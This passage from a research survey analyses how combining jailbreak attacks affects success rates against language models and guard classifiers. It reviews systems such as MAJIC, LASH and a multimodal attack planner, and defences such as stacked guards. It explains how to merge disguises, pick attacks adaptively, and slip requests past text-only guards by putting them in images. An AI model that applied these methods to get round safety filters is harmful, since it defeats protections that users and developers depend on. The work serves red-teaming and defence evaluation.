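| Average template, three rounds | 59.0% | 66.7% |
| Worst template, three rounds | 53% | 61% |

With the same number of attempts, using only the best template beats trying all three by 21 points on Mistral-7B and 9 on Qwen3-0.6B. But an attacker has to test the templates to learn which is best. Picking one at random would, on average, still beat trying all three by 11 points on Mistral-7B and do about as well on Qwen3-0.6B.

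PAIR revises its prompt after each refusal, so the table compares trying different attacks with revising one prompt. Maple and colleagues did not run one template three times from scratch, so the table does not compare different attacks with plain repetition.

That missing test makes the first-round results hard to interpret. On Mistral-7B, the three templates broke 19%, 17% and 24% of requests in one round. Independent attacks with those rates would cover

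$$1 - 0.81 \times 0.83 \times 0.76 = 48.9\%$$

and the real figure was 48%. On Qwen3-0.6B the same sum gives 67.7%, against a real 66%. The templates behaved almost as if they were independent, which sounds like good news for combining them. However, if success with any template is mostly luck, three fresh runs of a single template would look just as independent.

By the third round the unions were 88% and 93%, about 5 and 4 points lower than they would be if successes were independent. With 100 requests the gap could be chance, but we'd also expect it if a few requests are hard for every template.

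### When variety beats repetition

Suppose attack A works on only half of the requests, with a 0.4 chance per try, and attack B works on only the other half, with the same chance. Two tries of A break $0.5 \times (1 - 0.6^2) = 32\%$ of all requests, while one try of each attack breaks 40%. The gap grows with more attempts because A alone can never pass 50%. Ten tries of A reach 49.7%, compared with 92.2% for five tries of each.

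There is a general rule behind this example. Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the chances that one try of A or of B breaks request $i$, and assume that tries on the same request are independent. Write $U_{AA}$ for the expected share of $n$ requests that two tries of A break, $U_{BB}$ for two tries of B, and $U_{AB}$ for one of each. Then

$$U_{AB} = \frac{U_{AA} + U_{BB}}{2} + \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i - b_i)^2$$

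The last term is never negative, so trying each attack once does at least as well as picking one at random and repeating it. The advantage depends on how much the two attacks' success rates differ on individual requests. In the example, repeating either attack gives 32%, and the last term adds 8 points, for a total of 40%.

The rule doesn't guarantee that a mixture will beat the better attack. If A has a 0.4 chance of success on every request and B has only 0.1, two tries of A break 64% of requests, while one try of each breaks 46%. An attacker who knows that A is stronger on every request should use only A.

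Real attacks seldom have a hard ceiling like A's 50%. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) ran best-of-N with up to about 10,000 attempts per request on open models of intermediate size, and succeeded on most of the 400 requests. So when an attack seems never to work on a request, it often has a very small chance of working. But a company that watches for abuse is unlikely to let one user make 10,000 attempts, and within ten or twenty attempts a very small chance is nearly the same as none.

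Repeated attempts also need to differ from one another. *Depth, Not Breadth* describes a flaw in its own test, in which the researchers sent the same fixed prompt 100 times to a model set to give almost the same reply each time. The 100 attempts were effectively one attempt, and the researchers had to rerun the whole experiment with more random output. When a model's replies are this predictable, repeating a fixed template gains nothing, so a different attack will look better than repetition almost by default.

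### Comparisons at a fixed limit

*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) allowed each of 11 attacks up to 100 calls to the target per request. Fixed-template attacks stopped once they had used every template, because the target's settings made repeats pointless. On Llama-3.1 8B, TAP had a higher success rate than best-of-N after five calls (60.5% vs. 43.5%) but a lower one after 100 (91.5% vs. 96.0%). Since the better attack depends on the number of calls allowed, the best combination of attacks probably does too.

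Combining attacks can add almost nothing when one attack already succeeds nearly every time. ReNeLLM, in which an attacker model rewords the request and sets it inside another task, succeeded 98.7% of the time on average across five open or older models, so a second attack could raise that average by at most 1.3 points. However, a safety classifier judged those results, and ReNeLLM did much worse on newer models under a stricter judge.

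*JailbreakSkill* (2026) compares TAP with a program that can choose among 16 kinds of attack, allowing each at most ten calls to the target per request. The program averaged 72.0% on AdvBench to TAP's 70.9%, and 68.1% on HarmBench to TAP's 54.6%. The HarmBench result suggests that variety helps, but the lead could also come from one or two of the 16 attacks being stronger than TAP. Repeating the best of the 16 ten times, with new wording each time, would show whether variety explains the lead.

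Two approaches that make the same number of calls to the target don't necessarily take the same effort either. Nguyen and colleagues note that rewriting and scoring prompts takes extra computation, and a varied set of attacks may need more or less of it than a single attack. For someone attacking a commercial product, the number of calls is still the more important limit, because too many can lead to a ban.

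### Not knowing which attack will work

He and colleagues also tested several published attacks on three recent closed models, with up to 20 calls for each of 100 JailbreakBench requests. A reply counted as a success only if a GPT-4o judge gave it the highest score.

| Target | TAP | ReNeLLM | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% | 54% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43% | 21% | 12% |
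| Average | 35.0% | 35.3% | 7.0% |

TAP and ReNeLLM have nearly the same average, but neither is a good choice for all three models. An attacker who knew which of the two to use on each model would average 49%. Running both in full would do at least as well, but would take up to 40 calls per request. The attacks therefore complement each other across models, but union coverage would be needed to measure how far they overlap on a single model.

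An attacker can try to learn which attack suits a target. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 70 known jailbreaks and 15 open models. Testing every jailbreak on every request takes many queries (for example, 100,000 for 100 jailbreaks and 1,000 requests), so the researchers used bandit algorithms, which start by trying options more or less at random and gradually favour those that have worked. They trained the algorithms on about 9,000 requests before the test.

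The practice helped most on models with unusual weaknesses. One of the jailbreaks with the best overall record succeeded only 6% of the time on GPT-OSS-20B, while an algorithm that had learned from that model reached 49%. The learned preferences also transferred to other models to some extent. When Shukla and colleagues applied preferences learned on Llama-3.1 8B to xAI's Grok, 21% of attempts succeeded. They consider this result preliminary, partly because success rates on Grok varied with its settings and even the time of day.

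Trying five jailbreaks per request instead of one raised success by up to 36 points, and the best algorithm averaged 97% over the 15 models. That average overstates what the jailbreaks achieved, since the models complied with about 44% of the requests without any jailbreak. The gain of up to 36 points also comes from comparing five attempts with one. Repeating the same jailbreak five times would have been useless as a control, because Shukla and colleagues set the models to give the same reply to the same prompt.

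Shukla and colleagues also tried algorithms that take the wording of each request into account. This should have helped if some jailbreaks suit certain kinds of request, but these algorithms did worse than the ones that ignored the wording. The researchers aren't sure why, but suspect the cause is how they represented the requests. Until someone finds a better way to choose, an attacker mostly has to try different attacks to learn which one breaks a request. Union coverage is what an attacker who always chose the right attack could achieve with one attempt per request, so real attackers need more attempts to reach it.

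### Eleven attacks on guarded models

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Blind, Not Weak*, measured how much each attack in a set contributes when a guard screens the model's input. Of their eleven attacks, five rewrite the request in another form of text, such as formal logic or code, and six put it into an image. The results below are for Qwen2.5-VL 7B, an open vision-language model, behind each of five guards.

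Zhang and colleagues also added a defence in front of the guard. It has the model transcribe any text in the image and restate the request in plain English, so the guard can screen what the user is really asking for.

| Guard | Best attack, guard alone | Union, guard alone | Best attack, defence added | Union, defence added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 45% | 77% | 46% | 68% |
| LlamaGuard-3 | 36% | 66% | 49% | 78% |
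| Qwen3Guard | 41% | 75% | 48% | 68% |
| ThinkGuard | 42% | 79% | 52% | 81% |
| GuardReasoner | 61% | 84% | 47% | 71% |

When a guard was the only defence, the best single attack broke 53 to 73% of the requests that at least one attack broke. Only other attacks broke the rest, so the attacks did complement each other, but many were redundant. Zhang and colleagues removed each attack in turn and checked whether the total number of broken requests fell. It fell for four to six of the eleven attacks when a guard was present, and for only three when the model had no defence. Each of the other attacks broke only requests that at least one other attack also broke.

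Averaged over the five guards, the added defence lowered the average attack's success rate from about 19% to 13%. The combined success rate of all eleven attacks, counting a success when any one of them worked, fell only from 76% to 73%. A developer who looked only at the average would think the defence had removed a third of the danger, but an attacker who could try all eleven attacks would still succeed almost as often as before.

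The union still uses eleven attempts, while the best attack uses one. The models gave their most likely reply each time, so repeating the same prompt would have added nothing, but new versions of the best attack might have closed part of the gap.

### When attacks fail together

The benefit from combining shrinks when a defence stops several attacks for the same reason. For two attacks with success rates $a$ and $b$,

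$$\mathrm{UC} = a + b - ab - \mathrm{cov}$$

where the covariance, $\mathrm{cov}$, is how much more often both attacks succeed on the same request than independence would predict. A shared defence raises it.

Suppose a filter always blocks 60% of requests because it recognises their topic under any disguise. On the other 40%, each attack works half the time, independently of the others. Each attack then breaks 20% of all requests, as in the story, cipher and persuasion example. Any two attacks both succeed on 10% of requests, compared with 4% if they were independent across all requests. The covariance is therefore 0.06, and two attacks cover 30% of requests instead of 36%. Three cover $0.4 \times (1 - 0.5^3) = 35\%$ instead of 48.8%. Adding more attacks of this kind can't raise the total above 40%.

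The six image attacks looked different but relied mostly on the same weakness. Four of the five guards read only text, so they blocked none of the attacks, whether the words were faint, partly covered or drawn as a flowchart. Transcribing the images let these guards block 67 to 90% of the attacks.

Two attacks held up better. One hid the request in code, and the defence often restated it as a harmless programming task. For 18 to 27% of the requests, this was the only attack that worked. The other scattered the request across a grid of unrelated questions and was the only one that worked for 6 to 13%. No other attack was the only one that worked for more than 6%.

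On average, the union's lead over the best single attack fell from 31 points with a guard alone to 25 with the added defence. This drop is consistent with the argument, but the evidence is modest because the lead shrank by 8 to 14 points with three of the guards and hardly changed with the other two. Individual results also moved by up to 10 points when Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment.

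An output filter could make attacks fail together even more often, because it can block the same harmful reply whichever disguise produced it. Account bans also make attacks less independent, since failed attempts of any kind count against the same user.

Combining defences can also help. Zhang and colleagues paired their defence with an existing one that paraphrases each prompt several times and takes a majority vote. Different attacks got past each defence, and few got past both, so the eleven attacks together succeeded on only 30% of requests. The lowest rate for any of their other main configurations was 43%. But the combination also refused 84% of a set of harmless questions that sounded risky, far too many for a commercial product.

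## Systems that combine attacks and their results

Suppose an attacker wants a chatbot to reveal the sawing trick and can disguise the request as a story, a cipher or a persuasive appeal. A program can combine these attacks in four main ways. It can try them in turn and keep whichever works best. It can use its remaining attempts on the requests that are still failing. It can learn which attack to try next, such as the persuasive appeal after the chatbot refuses a story. Or it can merge the attacks into one prompt, such as a story in which the apprentice makes the persuasive appeal.

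Trying attacks in turn can succeed only on requests where at least one of them would work alone. Merging attacks can in principle succeed where each would fail alone. This is the strongest claim made for any of the four approaches, so it needs the most careful test.

### Choosing the better of two attacks

Yang and Fu (2024) built the system described in *Transferable Ensemble Black-box Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models* for the Competition for LLM and Agent Safety 2024. The organisers supplied the harmful requests, the judge's instructions and PAP as a baseline attack. For each request, the system ran PAP and TAP in turn and kept the prompt with the higher jailbreak score. It then used extra computation on the requests with low scores. The entry achieved top performance in the jailbreaking track.

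The competition also rewarded prompts whose wording stayed close to the original request, so Yang and Fu added a step for that. These are the average jailbreak scores, which are not success rates:

| Method | Gemma 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| PAP | 0.696 | 0.685 |
| TAP | 0.845 | 0.851 |
| Better of the two, plus extra effort | 0.886 | 0.864 |
| The same, plus the wording step | 0.933 | 0.913 |

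Combining the attacks gained 0.041 over TAP on one model and 0.013 on the other. The wording step, which does not involve combining attacks, gained more on both models.

Even the small gain from combining is partly built into the method. A judge's score for a prompt varies by chance, and picking the higher of two scores favours the one that happened to get lucky. If two prompts are equally good, with a true score of $\mu$ and independent normal errors of standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected value of the higher score is

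$$\mathbb{E}[\max(S_1, S_2)] = \mu + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx \mu + 0.56\,\sigma$$

With a standard deviation of 0.05, this adds 0.028 to the score without any real improvement, unless someone scores the chosen prompts again. The combined system also did more work than TAP because it ran a second attack and retried the difficult requests. TAP might have closed the gap with the same extra effort.

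### Learning which attack to try next

Qi, Shao and colleagues, in *MAJIC*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, treat the choice of the next attack as a Markov chain, a process in which the next step depends only on the current one. Their program first practises on Llama-3 8B with 50 harmful requests. For each pair of disguises, it records how often disguise $j$ succeeds after disguise $i$ has failed, then converts these rates into the probability of choosing $j$ next:

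$$A_{ij} = \frac{N_{\text{succeed}}(j \mid i)}{N_{\text{fail}}(i)}, \qquad M_{ij} = \frac{e^{A_{ij}/T}}{\sum_k e^{A_{ik}/T}}$$

The constant $T$ controls how strongly the program favours disguises that have worked more often. Suppose that after a failed story, the persuasive appeal worked 60% of the time and the cipher 30%. With $T = 0.3$, the program would choose persuasion 73% of the time and the cipher 27%. During the real attack, it adjusts these probabilities according to what works on the target. The attacker model can also rewrite a failed prompt instead of starting again, so MAJIC may also merge several disguises in one prompt.

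Qi and colleagues tested whether the learned order mattered by running the same pool of disguises on GPT-4o in a fixed order and in a random order. AutoDAN-Turbo, the best of the six rival attacks they compared, builds its own library of strategies but does not learn an order in this way.

| Attack on GPT-4o (HarmBench requests) | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 65.2% | 33.4 |
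| Fixed order | 68.5% | 31.6 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 84.7% | 25.7 |
| MAJIC | 95.7% | 13.1 |

MAJIC scores 27 to 30 points higher than its own two unordered versions. All three use the same disguises, so the gap is good evidence that learning helps, but it doesn't show that the order of the disguises matters. If one disguise were the best on GPT-4o, MAJIC would learn to choose it after every failure, and a simpler program that learned only which disguise works best might do as well.

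The attacks compared with MAJIC do not seem to have been given too few queries. A transferred GCG attack that never succeeded on Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged exactly 80 queries per request, which suggests a limit of 80, while MAJIC's published results go up to a limit of 40. But the query counts leave out MAJIC's practice on Llama-3. If MAJIC's probabilities also carry over from one request to the next on the target, later requests benefit from the queries made for earlier ones.

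MAJIC separated its search from its final scoring better than most such systems do. GPT-4o guided the search, and the HarmBench classifier determined the final success rate. Following StrongREJECT, Qi and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate how specific and convincing the replies were on a scale from 0 to 1. MAJIC's attacks on GPT-4o averaged only 0.55 despite a 95.7% success rate, so many of the successes were probably only partly useful to an attacker.

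MAJIC's reported success rate against GPT-4o on AdvBench was 94.5%. Fang and colleagues got 86.0% when they rebuilt the attack and matched the original settings. They worked only from the paper's text, which may have lowered their result. For five other attacks, their versions averaged 66.5% when built from text alone and 86.3% when they also had the original code. Their reproduction of JailExpert, another attack that combines strategies, scored higher than the original, with 90% on GPT-4 against a published 76%.

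Still, 86.0% is also the rate that Qi and colleagues reported for AutoDAN-Turbo on the same model and data set. If the reproduction is more accurate, MAJIC has no lead in success rate on GPT-4o. Its result on Claude 3.5 Sonnet is harder to dismiss, because it succeeded on about 41% of requests while none of the six rivals reached 4%.

Later systems let an AI agent choose the attacks. *RedEvoAgent* (2026) gives an agent seven attack tools and lets it decide from experience which to apply next and when to query the target. The agent in *AutoRISE* (2026) instead rewrites the program that selects and combines the techniques. One of *AutoRISE*'s two published sets of test prompts came from attacking GPT-5.4 and the reasoning model o4-mini.

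### Planning text and images together

In August 2026, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues at ByteDance tested a combined attack on GPT-5. Their paper, *A Multimodal Automatic Redteaming Evaluation based on Atomic Jailbreak Strategy Decoupling*, sorts 30 known techniques into six groups, three for text and three for images. A language model plans each attempt by picking one technique from each group, avoiding choices that would interfere with one another. Other models then produce a text and a picture that carry out the plan. This is a merging design because all six techniques go into the same attempt.

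With up to ten queries per request, it succeeded on 97.7% of 350 requests to GPT-5, compared with 64.6% for the best rival. Zhao and colleagues then removed parts of the system and retested it on the 50 requests about illegal activities:

| Version tested on GPT-5 | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 8% | not given |
| Image techniques only | 24% | 8.70 |
| Text techniques only | 94% | 2.42 |
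| Text and image, chosen at random | 94% | 3.24 |
| Text and image, chosen by the planner | 100% | 1.90 |

The planner succeeded on all 50 requests, and choosing techniques at random succeeded on 47. The best rival succeeded on 88% of this category, which is lower than random choice, so most of the system's lead seems to come from the techniques and the models that carry them out.

The planner looks more useful per query. Dividing successes by queries gives about 0.94/3.24, or 29%, for random choice and 1/1.90, or 53%, for the planner. Ten independent tries at 29% would succeed about 97% of the time, so success rates under a ten-query limit show little of this difference. It would matter much more to an attacker who expected a ban after two or three attempts.

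GPT-4.1 both decided when the search could stop and gave the final score, so its mistakes directly affect the success rate. One GPT-5 reply that the paper prints as harmful reads largely like general advice on packing and moving fragile cargo. This looks like the semantic drift Huang and colleagues described, in which disguising a request changes its meaning. One example can't show how common this was, but it is a reason to want human labels for a success rate as high as 97.7%.

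The target matters too. GPT-5 is a reasoning model, and Zhao and colleagues attribute the failure of the image-only attacks to a guard outside the model, so they may have been testing more than the model itself. But they used the August 2025 version, which is well behind the best systems of late 2026. The lowest success rate among their five targets, 83.1%, was on a small open model that researchers had tuned for safety.

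### Merging prompts with LASH

Nafi, Suya and colleagues (2026), in *LASH*, observed that no single attack was best for every model and category of harm. Of the four black-box attacks they tested, TAP was the best on three of six models and led or tied in five of ten categories of harm, and other attacks led in the rest. Their program tries to combine the advantages of several attacks in one prompt.

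It works in four steps:

1. The program runs PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN-Turbo briefly on a request. Each produces one "seed" prompt, which need not work.
2. It selects some of the seeds and gives each a weight.
3. A language model, the composer, reads the original request, the seeds and their weights, and writes a single new prompt that borrows more from the seeds with higher weights.
4. The target replies and a judge scores the reply. The program keeps the weights that scored best, changes them slightly at random and tries again.

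The weights come from a list of numbers $z_1, \dots, z_k$, one for each of the $k$ selected seeds:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{z_j}}$$

For a story, a cipher and a persuasive appeal with $z = (1, 0, 0)$, the weights are 58%, 21% and 21%, so the composer would write mostly a story. A language model can't follow such percentages exactly, so they serve as rough guidance. Each change of weights also makes the composer write a new prompt, which gives the attack another chance even if the new weights are no better. Some of the apparent benefit of optimising the weights may therefore come from repeated attempts with different wording.

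Nafi and colleagues tested the program on the 100 JailbreakBench requests. They counted a reply as a success if it contained no refusal phrase and GPT-4o-mini scored it at least 9 out of 10.

| Target | LASH | Best single attack |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 80% | 31% (TAP) |
| Llama-3 8B | 89% | 68% (TAP) |
| Vicuna 7B | 83% | 70% (AutoDAN, white-box) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79% | 81% (FlipAttack) |
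| GPT-4o-mini | 85% | 62% (AutoDAN-Turbo) |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 31% | 24% (TAP) |

LASH averages 74.5%, compared with 40.7% for TAP, the best single attack overall. An attacker who knew which black-box attack worked best on each model would average 52.5%.

FlipAttack, which beat LASH on Gemini, transforms the request once without searching, while LASH used an average of 28 queries per request. FlipAttack was also not among the seeds, so LASH could not draw on it. On GPT-5.4-nano, the newest target, LASH led by seven requests out of 100, which could easily be due to chance.

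### Whether the comparison was fair

Nafi and colleagues gave every attack that searches by querying the target the same limit of 160 queries, and they counted the queries that produced LASH's seeds toward its limit. This is a better control than most papers on combined attacks use. LASH used 30 queries on average, fewer than any of the other three attacks under this limit.

Although the methods had equal query limits, they did not use equal numbers of queries. TAP averaged 4.6 queries per request on Llama-3, even though it failed on 32 of the 100 requests. If it had spent all 160 queries on each of those failures, its average would have been at least 51. It must have stopped early, probably because its own judge had accepted a reply that GPT-4o-mini later rejected, or because it had discarded every branch of its search. The same happened on Gemini, where TAP failed on 49 requests and averaged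 10.7 queries.

LASH uses GPT-4o-mini both to guide its search and to decide the final result, so it does not stop early on a reply that the final judge would reject. It continues until GPT-4o-mini accepts a reply or the search runs out. Some of its lead may therefore come from optimizing for the judge that scores it. A simple check would be to let TAP and the other attacks continue until GPT-4o-mini accepted a reply, and then have people or a different judge score every attack's results.

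GPT-4o-mini was also the composer and one of the six targets, so on that target the same model wrote the prompts, answered them and marked the answers. When Nafi and colleagues used Qwen2.5 14B as the composer instead, LASH still had success rates of 79 to 93% on the older models. On GPT-5.4-nano, the newest target, its success rate fell from 31% to 16%, below TAP's 24%, so its lead there depends on which model is the composer.

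Nafi and colleagues also tested whether merging attacks works better than trying each component separately. Their "Seed-Oracle" counts a request as broken if any seed breaks it. LASH beat it on all six models, for example by 80% to 49% on Llama-2 and 83% to 65% on Vicuna, so the merged prompts broke requests that the seeds did not. But the seeds came from deliberately short runs, with at most 20 queries in total, while LASH had up to 140 more. An attacker trying every component would run each one in full.

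The Llama-2 figure is also hard to reconcile with the main results. At the full limit, PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN-Turbo broke 1%, 31% and 7% of requests to Llama-2, so together they can't have broken more than 39%. Yet their short runs reportedly broke 49%. Chance differences in the wording of the prompts could explain some of this, or successes may have been counted differently in the two tests.

The main results allow a rough estimate of the missing comparison. If the three attacks succeed or fail independently on each request, running all of them in full would give these rates:

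| Target | LASH | All three attacks in full, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 80% | 36% |
| Llama-3 8B | 89% | 87% |
| Vicuna 7B | 83% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79% | 82% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 31% | 34% |

On the three commercial models, the estimated success rate from trying all three attacks matches or slightly beats that of LASH. The real rates would probably be somewhat lower, because a request that is hard for one attack is often hard for the others. Running all three in full would also take about 182 queries per request on average, six times as many as LASH, although an attacker who stopped at the first success would need fewer. On these models, merging attacks therefore seems more useful for saving queries than for breaking requests that nothing else can. On Llama-2, however, LASH doubled the highest rate that the three attacks could have reached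 together.

Another test set all the weights equal, which reduced the success rate on GPT-4o-mini from 85% to 24%. Nafi and colleagues take this as proof that the learned weights matter. But a version with fixed weights has nothing to search over, so it may also have made far fewer attempts. Random weights with the same number of attempts would be a better control.

The LASH paper also looks for an explanation in the activations of Llama-2 and Llama-3. It uses a simple classifier, trained to predict from these activations whether an attack would succeed. LASH's prompts produced more success-like activations than most other attacks. Copying activations from a successful LASH run into a run with a failed seed raised the classifier's score, and copying in the other direction lowered it. This suggests that merging changes how the model represents the request. However, the experiment measured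 the classifier's score, not whether the model answered, so it can't confirm that the change caused the jailbreaks.

### LASH against defences

Nafi and colleagues also tested all the attacks against three defences. SmoothLLM makes random changes to the prompt, which tends to disrupt attacks that depend on exact wording. A perplexity filter rejects text that looks unnatural. Llama Guard 3 screens both the prompt and the reply.

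| Defence | LASH, average success | Best other attack, average success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 40.7% (TAP) |
| Perplexity filter | 70.8% | 40.7% (TAP) |
| SmoothLLM | 41.5% | 24.8% (TAP) |
| Llama Guard 3 | 18.0% | 18.5% (AutoDAN-Turbo) |

The perplexity filter has little effect because the composer writes ordinary English. Llama Guard removed about three quarters of LASH's successes and all of its lead, as one would expect from a guard that also reads the reply. LASH's search does not account for defences, which Nafi and colleagues list as a limitation. A version that did might do better, but the problem would be harder than the one in the main table.

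### Frontier models and deployed systems

None of LASH's targets was a frontier reasoning model with its company's full safeguards. GPT-5.4-nano belongs to the smallest and cheapest tier of its generation, and the other two commercial targets date from 2024 or early 2025. MAJIC's targets were no newer. The FAR.AI leaderboard, whose attacks combine several techniques, is the closest thing to a test of combined attacks on leading deployed systems. Those attacks produced no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but unlike MAJIC's and LASH's, they did not adapt to the target's replies.

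Anthropic has also studied how much accuracy its own models lose under elaborate jailbreaks. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 28 jailbreaks, some using one trick and some combining several. Most came from experienced testers who had attacked deployed safeguards. The researchers put multiple-choice questions, mostly on biology, inside each jailbreak to measure the loss.

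Jailbreaks that added more text tended to reduce accuracy more (rank correlation 0.69). Stacking techniques therefore lowers accuracy, since the model has to work through the disguise before it can answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost a third of its accuracy on average, often because it failed to decode the request at all, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it could reason at length. An attacker who combines several disguises may thus get poor answers from a small model but answers nearly as good as usual from a large one, if the safeguards let the prompt through.

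Zhu and colleagues applied each of 28 jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology requests and ran the exchanges through the classifier that protects Anthropic's stronger models. The classifier blocked most of the jailbreaks nearly every time, however complicated they were. One automated attack got past it on at least 92% of requests with little loss of accuracy, but that attack had optimised its prompts against the classifier itself. This suggests that adapting to the actual defence matters more than the number of techniques in a prompt.

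### Combining defences

Defenders can combine methods too. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested 19 attacks and 15 defences. They grouped the defences by whether they act on the prompt before it reaches the model, on the wording of the prompt, or on the finished reply. Within each group of attacks, every attack had the same number of queries.

They also repeated the plain request as many times as the attacks were tried, a control that LASH and MAJIC lack. On Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning off, 80 repetitions of the plain request succeeded 9% of the time. TAP reached 17% and ReNeLLM 12%, but PAP reached 3% and another attack, GPTFuzzer, 1%. PAP's attempts covered 40 persuasion techniques, so variety alone did not help it. On GPT-4o, by contrast, all four attacks succeeded at least three times as often as repetition.

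To compare defences, Luo and Han chose five effective attacks and averaged how far each defence reduced their success rates:

$$\text{reduction} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} \frac{\mathrm{ASR}_a - \mathrm{ASR}'_a}{\mathrm{ASR}_a}$$

Here $A$ is the set of attacks, and $\mathrm{ASR}_a$ and $\mathrm{ASR}'_a$ are the success rates of attack $a$ without and with the defence. If a defence cuts one attack from 80% to 8% and another from 50% to 10%, the reductions are 90% and 80%, which average 85%. They measured this average reduction on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, and the quality of ordinary answers on three other models.

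| Defence | Reduction in attack success | Change in answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| Best single guard | 79.9% | −9.6% |
| Two guards on the prompt | 86.7% | −9.6% |
| Two guards on the prompt, two on the reply | 94.6% | −7.8% |
| Two on the prompt, three on the reply, and a safety reminder | 97.4% | −9.2% |

A good combination of defences was therefore much safer than the best single guard and did no more damage to ordinary answers. Adding guards without choosing them carefully helped less. A fourth guard on the prompt raised the reduction from 94.2% to 95.4%, but it also raised the loss of answer quality from 9.9% to 11.5%.

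Guards overlap in what they miss, just as attacks overlap in what they break. The two prompt guards in the third row achieve a reduction of 82.3% by themselves, and the two reply guards 83.7%. If they failed independently, the combination would reach about

$$1 - (1 - 0.823)(1 - 0.837) = 97.1\%$$

The measured figure was 94.6%, so about 5.4% of the attacks' original success remained, nearly twice the 2.9% expected under independence. This calculation is rough because the percentages are averages over five attacks and many attempts.

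Adding guards also raises the chance of blocking a harmless question. Luo and Han tested this on two newer small models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. On 200 HarmBench requests, the strongest combination of guards reduced attack success by 100% for GPT-5.4-mini and 96.3% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. But it also rejected about 8% of 250 harmless prompts chosen to sound risky, none of which the models had rejected without it.

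The figures for combined defences may be too favourable, because Luo and Han picked their five attacks for how well they worked on undefended models, and none was designed to get past these particular guards. They left out the leading proprietary models because attacks almost never succeeded on them in pilot runs, and because companies may tighten the filters on accounts that repeatedly break the rules. Any system that combines attacks by making more attempts may therefore face stricter filters as it goes along.
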